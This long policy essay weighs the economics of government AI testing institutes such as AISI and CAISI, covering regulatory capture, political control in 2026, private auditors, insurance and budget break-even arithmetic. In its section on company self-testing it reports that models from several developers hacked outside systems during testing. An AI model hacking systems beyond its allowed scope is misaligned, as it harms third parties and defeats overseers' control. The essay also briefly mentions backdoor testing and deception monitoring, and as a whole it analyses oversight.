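Five examples can't prove any of this. They are all American, and we know about them mainly because disasters or public complaints led to investigations. Agencies that attracted little attention leave fewer records, whether they prevented accidents or did nothing.

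### How far the analogy holds

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. River steamboats had settled on one basic engine by the end of the 1830s, so a pressure test written in 1852 stayed useful for years. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency still failed to keep track of the changes. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it would quadruple during a ten-month inquiry like NASA's. A legislature should therefore require testing by law but let the agency rewrite the tests.

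AI also serves many more purposes. The same model can write letters, find software flaws and decide benefit claims, so no single test can show that it is safe. Drug regulation offers a partial answer. The FDA approves a medicine for particular uses, and a government could likewise approve a system for deciding benefit claims without judging everything else the underlying model can do. This is a reason to give most of the work to existing regulators and keep the AI institute's own task narrow, such as testing whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks.

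Few companies make frontier models, so Boeing is the closest match. A small team can get to know a handful of companies well, but it may also come to share their views, and a government will hesitate to punish a company it depends on. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for an initial $12 million, after making more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations. But the comparison with aircraft fails for open-weight models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

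A government will also find it harder to learn whether an AI agency works. Langlois and colleagues had 36 years of data, with explosions in every year. Suppose AI would cause a disaster once every 20 years on average, and a good agency would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster would be about 37% without the agency and 61% with it, so such a period would be only weak evidence that the agency had helped. Legislators would learn more by counting the serious flaws that the agency's staff found before anyone else and that developers then fixed.

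## The case for leaving the work to industry

Some economists would leave most AI testing to the companies that make the models, because those companies know their models best, pay better salaries than government does and lose customers when a product fails. They would also point to the failures of these older agencies. Boeing's regulator sided with Boeing, steamboat inspectors took money from boat owners, and slow drug reviews kept useful medicines from patients.

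The argument is stronger if alignment is easy. A company whose model ignores instructions suffers much of the harm itself, and the police already deal with people who use ordinary tools to commit crimes. President Trump expressed a similar view in September, when he said there should be "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) notes that he did not explain how self-regulation would work.

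### Public choice theory

Public choice theory treats officials and politicians as people with interests of their own, such as a bigger budget, a better job later or re-election. A market failure is therefore not enough to justify a new agency, because the agency may fail too.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million customers £2 a year and gives each of four companies £25 million. The companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer will write a letter over £2. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938. He also found that American states where lorries competed more closely with railways tended to set stricter lorry weight limits in the 1930s.

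The main reply is that industries sometimes lose fights over regulation. In 1978 Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline fares and routes, even though most big airlines had opposed it. Regulatory capture is therefore not certain, and the risk is probably greatest when only the industry is paying attention.

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) explains why agencies might grow too large. It assumes that the head of an agency wants the biggest possible budget and that only the agency knows what its work costs. The agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the legislature accepts anything worth at least its price. Suppose an institute's first test of the year is worth £1 million, each further test is worth £10,000 less than the one before, and every test costs £600,000.

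| Tests a year | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | £32 million | £24 million | £8 million |
| 80 | £48 million | £48 million | Nothing |

The best number of tests is about 40, because each test after that costs more than it is worth. Niskanen's agency would run 80, and the loss on the last 40 would cancel everything the public gained from the first 40.

Later studies gave this theory mixed support. Agency heads tend to ask for more money, but officials don't earn much more when their agencies grow. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about money they can spend freely than about their total budget. Legislatures can also ask private testers what a test should cost. The American centre hasn't grown too large, since ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which fits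 Stigler's theory better than Niskanen's, though OpenAI may simply think the testing is useful.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman tried to measure what a 1962 law cost the public by requiring American drug companies to prove that new medicines work, not just that they are safe. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market to predict that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, roughly as many as before, but only about 16 did. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

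Critics reply that fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too, so the law can't explain the whole fall. The government also reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about 30% of them ineffective. But Peltzman was right that people rarely notice a useful product that never appears, so regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something good.

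For AI, this loss would include the work people couldn't do during the 18 days Fable was offline. Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release, so their tests currently cause little delay. A law requiring a licence for each new model could cause much more.

### How these arguments apply to AI institutes

An institute that can test models only by invitation has a reason to go easy on the companies that invite it. AISI has already been unable to test one model because the company didn't submit it. Staff may also hope to work for the companies they test, or may have worked for them before. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Taylor moved in the other direction, setting up the centre before going on to run an AI company. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) calls for public, standardised testing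 tools.

Some evidence suggests that AISI's findings aren't lenient. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that the American centre found. The centre may have been too gentle, but it may also have been too small or have reported its findings privately.

Compulsory tests may favour large firms even if nobody intends it. A £2 million test would cost a company with £20 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but would cost one with £10 million 20%. A large developer that sincerely believes in strict testing can still benefit from it.

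An institute may also look for a new danger when the old one fades. President Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio, and after a vaccine arrived it turned to birth defects. That work was useful, so a change of purpose isn't necessarily wasteful. If alignment proves easy, AISI will probably report that some other danger has become urgent, and it may be right. Legislators can look for evidence of each danger it reports.

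| Suspicion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute softens its findings | Drafts are harsher than the published reports, or open-weight models get worse reviews than similar models from companies that control access | It publishes serious flaws in the models of companies it depends on |
| Its tests favour large firms | Small developers leave the market once a test becomes compulsory | Small developers pay less, or low-risk models are exempt |
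| It exaggerates new dangers | Outside scientists and crime figures don't support its warnings, and it never closes a team | Others documented the danger first, and it closes teams whose work is done |

### Political control of CAISSI in 2026

Stigler's theory would lead one to expect companies to control an AI institute. In 2026 politicians did more to control CAISSI.

Accounts differ on why Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director in April after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. According to the Commerce Department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Neither account mentions any doubt about Burns's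 ability.

Transformer reported that in May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had stopped the centre's public reports. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the order covers reports on the capabilities of leading AI models.

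One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a report on which model is best at hacking also helps hackers. The executive order of 2 June had already classified the government's hacking tests and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's work but objected to the halt. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

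The halt turned out to be partial. NIST has since published some guidance and assessments of three Chinese models, but its list of publications shows no evaluation of an American model since then. In July the British and American testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models were unnamed. Readers therefore could not learn which of them were the most dangerous.

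The reports on Chinese models may have changed too. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. The administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to research both and publish "as appropriate".

Meanwhile, the centre was losing influence. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws, but did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Fall resigned the same month.

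The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records of the government's secret framework for testing AI models and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stresses that these pages reveal very little of the framework. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

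### Should Congress close the centre or protect it?

An opponent of government testing could argue that a legislature can't choose who will run a testing centre in five years. This administration changed the centre's leader, name and publications without a vote in Congress. A future administration could use the centre to clear a friendly company's model or condemn a critic's. A president has less control over private testers, and if one becomes corrupt, buyers can turn to another.

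This is a good reason not to rely on a single public body, but a weak reason to have none. Transformer's sources said the centre was still testing frontier models after the halt, so officials could still learn from the results even though the public couldn't. If the centre closed, officials would lose those results too.

It would be better to protect the centre, though the law now makes that harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) warns that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is unclear. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, so a fixed term might not protect a director from dismissal.

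A duty to publish would be more durable because it wouldn't depend on who held the job. Congress could require the centre to send every finished assessment to the relevant committees at once, and to publish it after 60 days unless a named official gave a written security reason for withholding part of it. An administration could abuse that exception, but Congress and the courts could examine the written reasons. If Congress won't pass such a rule, money for public reports would probably do more good at a university or non-profit, while the government kept its classified testing.

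### Testing by companies and by METR

Companies already find many of their own models' faults. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during testing. Anthropic announced its incidents, which involved three companies. But news of Meta's incident and of a second company affected by OpenAI's agents came from press reports, so self-testing doesn't guarantee that a company will tell the public the results.

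An outside reviewer can do better if the company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after publication, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said this was because of what it expected from future models.

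METR, a private group, publicly contradicted Anthropic, the company that gave it access, while CAISI was publishing nothing comparable about American models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic could refuse to take part next time. A government tester with a legal right to the full evidence could brief ministers without publishing anything useful to rivals.

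### Licensed private auditors

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearing house to accredit private auditors and assign them to AI developers, who would no longer choose their own. Industry fees would pay for the work.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

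The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. It also needed people who could repeat the measurements, which a small government team could do for AI. If an auditor falsified 5 of 50 audits and the team repeated 10 chosen at random, it would have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one false audit.

The opt-in fees are a serious weakness in the federation's scheme. A developer that expects a bad audit could stay out, unless the law or its customers required an audit.

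### Insurers and certifiers

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL Solutions, began in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires. The insurers had a strong interest in accurate tests because they paid for the damage. Similarly, Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures since 1866.

Insurance works well when accidents are common and someone has to pay for them. An insurer with 100,000 policies, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a fire per year, sees about 500 fires a year, so it soon learns which products are dangerous. It could learn almost as quickly which chatbots promise customers refunds they aren't owed.

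Insurance works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing £50 billion of harm, but its developer's policy pays out at most £500 million. The expected harm is £50 million a year, while the insurer's expected payout is only £500,000. The insurer would therefore pay for only a small part of the prevention that would benefit society. Insurers might even refuse to cover AI at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims.

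Private standards bodies can be captured too. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes America's electrical code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that they could be liable under antitrust law.

Certification also gets some of its force from the state. American workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a government-recognised laboratory, such as UL.

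### The antitrust suit

AI companies could try to agree on safety limits among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

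The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because rivals can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. An actual agreement to delay new models would be legally riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Stigler's theory helps explain why courts are suspicious of such agreements, since agreeing to release fewer or weaker products can also protect profits.

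Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it easier for companies to share test methods and incident reports, but they would still need clear public authority to jointly limit what they release.

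Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, according to the Ukrainian article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). FINRA is private, but most brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body with the same powers would therefore be less self-regulating than the term "industry body" suggests.

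### Which functions need public authority

| Function | What private bodies can do | What needs public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing general ability and reliability | Nearly all of it | Punishing false claims |
| Certifying and insuring ordinary products | Most of it | Making sellers liable for harm |
| Auditing a developer's internal risks | Most of the technical work | Compelling access and checking the auditors |
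| Testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Build and run many of the tests | Supplying classified knowledge and authorising dangerous experiments |
| Limiting what all developers release | Propose limits and ways to measure them | Imposing the limits and enforcing them |
| Inspecting the government's own use of AI | Analyse the records that officials release | Compelling officials to hand over the rest |

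Much of the work in the middle column can move to industry with little loss, provided the government keeps enough experts to recognise a bad audit. Handing over compulsory access or classified testing would be a mistake, because a private body would have to ask for powers that the government already has. CAISSI's experience in 2026 is also a reason not to let ministers control inspection of the government itself.

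## What budget these functions justify

Even a job that only a government can do may cost more than it is worth. To set a budget for an AI institute, officials need to estimate roughly what each of its functions is worth, excluding any benefit from preventing misalignment.

### How to value an institute

Officials first list the functions and estimate each one's counterfactual value. The figures in this example are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

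| Function | Total benefit | Benefit others would provide | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for help with weapons and hacking | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Advising ministers and legislators | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Helping agencies buy AI | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Measurement and standards | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Helping to investigate incidents | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 270 | 130 | 140 |

Adding up the last column counts some benefits twice. If a minister delays a dangerous release because of a hacking test, the prevented attack is counted under both testing and advice. If the overlap is $25 million, the institute is worth $115 million a year. The value of checking whether alignment is easy belongs on a separate line.

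Officials then subtract the costs, including those that companies bear. Suppose the institute has a budget of $84 million and tests 12 models a year. If each test takes 20 weeks of an engineer's time at $10,000 a week, companies spend another $2.4 million, which leaves a net benefit of about $29 million. But suppose each test also delays a release by one day, and a day's use of a new model is worth $5 million to its developer and customers. The delays would cost $60 million, and the institute's total costs would exceed its benefits. Delays like these are mainly a risk under compulsory licensing.

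The last step is to compare the institute with other uses of the money. A net benefit of $29 million isn't good enough if spending the same sum on repairing hospital software would produce $50 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced several alternatives in October, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defences. Some of these programmes would make AISI's warnings about hacking more valuable, so officials should ask what the next million pounds would achieve in each.

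The table leaves out inspections for concentration of power, because any value for them would be a guess. A legislature should decide on those separately.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year as a limited centre, or $84 million as a fully equipped one, to carry out the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The centre had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

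The think tank advocates more funding, and it estimates what the tasks would cost, not what they would be worth. It calls $84 million "an exceptional return on investment" and compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, but that comparison doesn't measure the benefits. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. That looks too high, because AISI's budget is about 0.005% of British public spending, and the same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $350 million. Britain may also be spending the wrong amount.

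Four workstreams account for $52 million of the $84 million, enough for about 150 technical experts at $350,000 each. The rest covers support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. The published percentages for these costs bring the total to at most $79 million, so $84 million is best read as an upper estimate.

Later years could cost more than the estimate suggests. It assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the people who build tests to do other work. But hacking and biology tests have recently gone out of date much faster, so the centre would probably have to keep building new ones.

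### What easy alignment would cut

| Workstream | Cost | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Shrinks. Research on controlling disobedient models disappears, while research on resisting attacks continues |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | Survives almost whole, because it mainly concerns weapons, hacking, backdoors and security |
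| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million | Survives, including the comparisons with Chinese models |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | Survives, though part of it promotes American business |

All four workstreams would remain if alignment proved easy. Even if easy alignment eliminated the whole first budget line and a tenth of the second, the four would still cost $46 million, and the full budget would fall only from $84 million to about $74 million. The stronger reason to spend less is that others could do some of the work. For example, American companies would promote their own standards abroad without a government team.

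AISI would change much more, because it works on alignment, control and autonomy. If its 100 or so technical staff were spread evenly across its seven research areas, which they probably aren't, ending the alignment and control work and half the autonomy work would leave about 36 people needing new roles. Someone who reads transcripts for signs of deception could look for signs of misuse instead. A specialist in the theory of how models generalise would be harder to reassign. AISI could also let grants for outside alignment research expire.

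Both institutes would need more people who know about particular dangers. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for 34 new posts at CAISSI, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles mentions alignment. But none mentions biology either, and only two of the posts are for physical scientists, although the centre is supposed to test for chemical and biological threats.

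### What the two governments plan to spend

CAISSI probably has less money now than when the Institute for Progress made its estimate, because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Congress has not settled the budget for 2027. A stopgap law expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep spending near the previous year's level, which for CAISSI was up to $10 million.

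The president has requested $27 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he later withdrew. He admitted it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computing.

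Britain's DSIT, the department that oversaw AISI until this year's reorganisation, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. HM Treasury has since added £120 million. Spread over the three years to 2029/30, that money would bring AISI's budget to £100 million a year. The dollar figures in this table use the October exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

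| Budget or proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| CAISSI's 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| Limited centre | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Equipped centre | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |
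| AISI's plan before the extra £120 million | £60 million (about $80 million) |

An equipped CAISSI would therefore cost about as much as AISI already does. That makes the cost estimate more believable, but AISI spends some of its money on alignment research, which would be unnecessary if alignment proved easy.

The president's request also gives a rough idea of what extra money would buy. NIST expects CAISSI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the $16 million increase and four without it, so each extra report costs about $4 million. From 2029 it expects 12 reports instead of five, or about $2.3 million per extra report. These figures overstate the price of a report because the money also pays for research and equipment. However, the number of reports is a poor measure of the centre's value, since it could meet the target without changing any decisions. The administration's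 June halt to public capability reports makes the target harder to meet.

CAISSI may struggle to fill the new posts. The request budgets about $144,000 or $169,000 a year for most of the specialists, while the Institute for Progress assumed a salary of about $195,000 and said senior researchers would need more. The centre would probably get better results by hiring fewer people at higher salaries than by filling every post at the budgeted pay.

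### A break-even test

The largest benefit of an institute may be preventing a rare disaster, such as a major cyberattack. Nobody can estimate that benefit well, but officials can work out how large it would need to be. A budget of $84 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an $84 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points:

0.001 × $84 billion = $84 million.

The next table shows how the yearly benefit changes with the size of the loss and the reduction in its chance.

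| Loss | Chance falls by 0.01 points | By 0.1 points | By 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 billion | $0.84 million | $8.4 million | $84 million |
| $84 billion | $8.4 million | $84 million | $840 million |
| $840 billion | $84 million | $840 million | $8.4 billion |

Multiplying either the size of the losses or the reduction in risk by ten multiplies the benefit by ten. Past disasters give some idea of the size of the losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, and Covid-19 cost trillions. But there is no similar evidence on how much an AI institute lowers the chance of a disaster, and the true answer could be zero, so that assumption is the largest source of uncertainty in the result.

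It helps to break the reduction into steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost $84 billion. The institute has a 30% chance of spotting the danger when nobody else would, officials or developers act on 30% of its warnings, and their action prevents the attack half the time. The yearly chance of the attack then falls by

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00045,

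or 0.045 percentage points, which is worth about $38 million a year. That would pay for the limited centre but not the equipped one. If a new law led people to act on 80% of the warnings, the benefit would rise to about $101 million, more than the equipped centre costs. Since the centre apparently had little influence over the Fable decision, Congress could probably gain more by requiring officials to respond to its findings than by doubling its staff.

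A budget can also break even overall when part of it costs more than it returns. Suppose the limited centre would lower the chance of the $84 billion loss by 0.06 percentage points and the equipped centre would lower it by 0.1. The limited centre would produce about $50 million of benefits for $26 million. The equipped centre would produce $84 million of benefits for $84 million, so the extra $58 million would buy only about $34 million of benefits. In that case, Congress should choose the limited centre.

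This kind of calculation justifies almost anything if the disaster is big enough. The equipped centre would break even by lowering the yearly chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by about 1 in 60,000, and no one could show that it hadn't done so. Officials can guard against this problem by asking which decision the institute would change and how that would prevent the disaster. They should also run the same calculation for alternatives such as disease surveillance, which would look just as cheap.

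### The cost of rebuilding a team

Closing a team saves money only while the government doesn't need the team. If a later generation of models proved hard to align, or a new kind of misuse appeared, the government would have to build a new one.

The Federation of American Scientists' figure of $155 million to $275 million for set-up is probably too high for rebuilding a closed team, because the government could keep the secure computers. But it would lose the people and their working relationships with developers. AISI began in 2023 and had just over 100 technical staff by the time DSIT published its 2025–26 accounts, so rebuilding a large team could take years.

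Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team costs $26 million a year and will have nothing useful to do for the next three years. If the government closed it and then needed it again, rebuilding would cost $60 million and take two years, and each year without the team would cause $60 million of harm. A core of 20 people would cost $7 million a year and could expand in six months for $15 million.

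| Choice | Cost if nobody needs the team again | Cost if the government needs it after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole team | $78 million | $78 million |
| Keep 20 people | $21 million | $66 million |
| Close the team | Nothing | $180 million |

Closing the team is cheapest if the chance of needing it again is below about 16%. Above that, keeping the core is better. Keeping everyone is never the best choice here because the core can expand quickly, but it would be a better choice if expansion took two years or if the staff had other useful work in the meantime.

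The core has to include people who can still test a new model, and those people need real work. Specialists who wait three years for an emergency will probably leave, and those who stay will fall behind. The testers could spend most of their time testing for misuse and a few weeks on each new generation of models.

A government can also lose a team without deciding to close it. ABC News reports that people have left CAISI and that the head of NIST is also the centre's acting director. If experienced staff keep leaving, Congress could have to pay to rebuild a centre it has already funded.

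### Moving work to ordinary agencies

Some functions would cost less or work better elsewhere. Statistical offices should track employment. HM Treasury's October plan includes £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs, and that money need not go through AISI. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies that already have specialists, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

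Ordinary measurement laboratories could take over much of the work on standards. NIST's AI work outside CAISI is already much larger than the centre's. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI for 2026, with no more than $10 million of that for expanding the work through the centre.

But moving a task saves money only if the new team has time to do it. The House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The president's request would cut quantum research by 32%, biotechnology by 35% and basic measurement work by about a fifth, while expanding CAISSI. Some older measurement projects have repaid their costs many times over, so Congress should be wary of cutting such projects to pay for AI tests.

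Agencies could also buy tests from CAISI under a law that lets one agency pay another for services. An agency's willingness to pay would be evidence that a test is worth having. This arrangement wouldn't work for tests that benefit everyone a little, because each agency would wait for another to pay.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department. Transformer points out that the Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The White House instead wants to take three senior officials from CAISI and have them report to its science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters. That might get warnings to decision-makers faster, but an already small centre would lose experienced leaders.

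If other agencies took over the work they can do well, CAISSI would closely resemble the limited centre. It would still test whether American and foreign models can help with weapons and hacking, and check them for backdoors and propaganda. It would run no hackathons and give intelligence agencies much less help in deciding what to look for. If alignment proves easy, a budget of about $26 million a year is therefore much easier to defend than $84 million, at least until the law requires someone to respond to what the centre finds.
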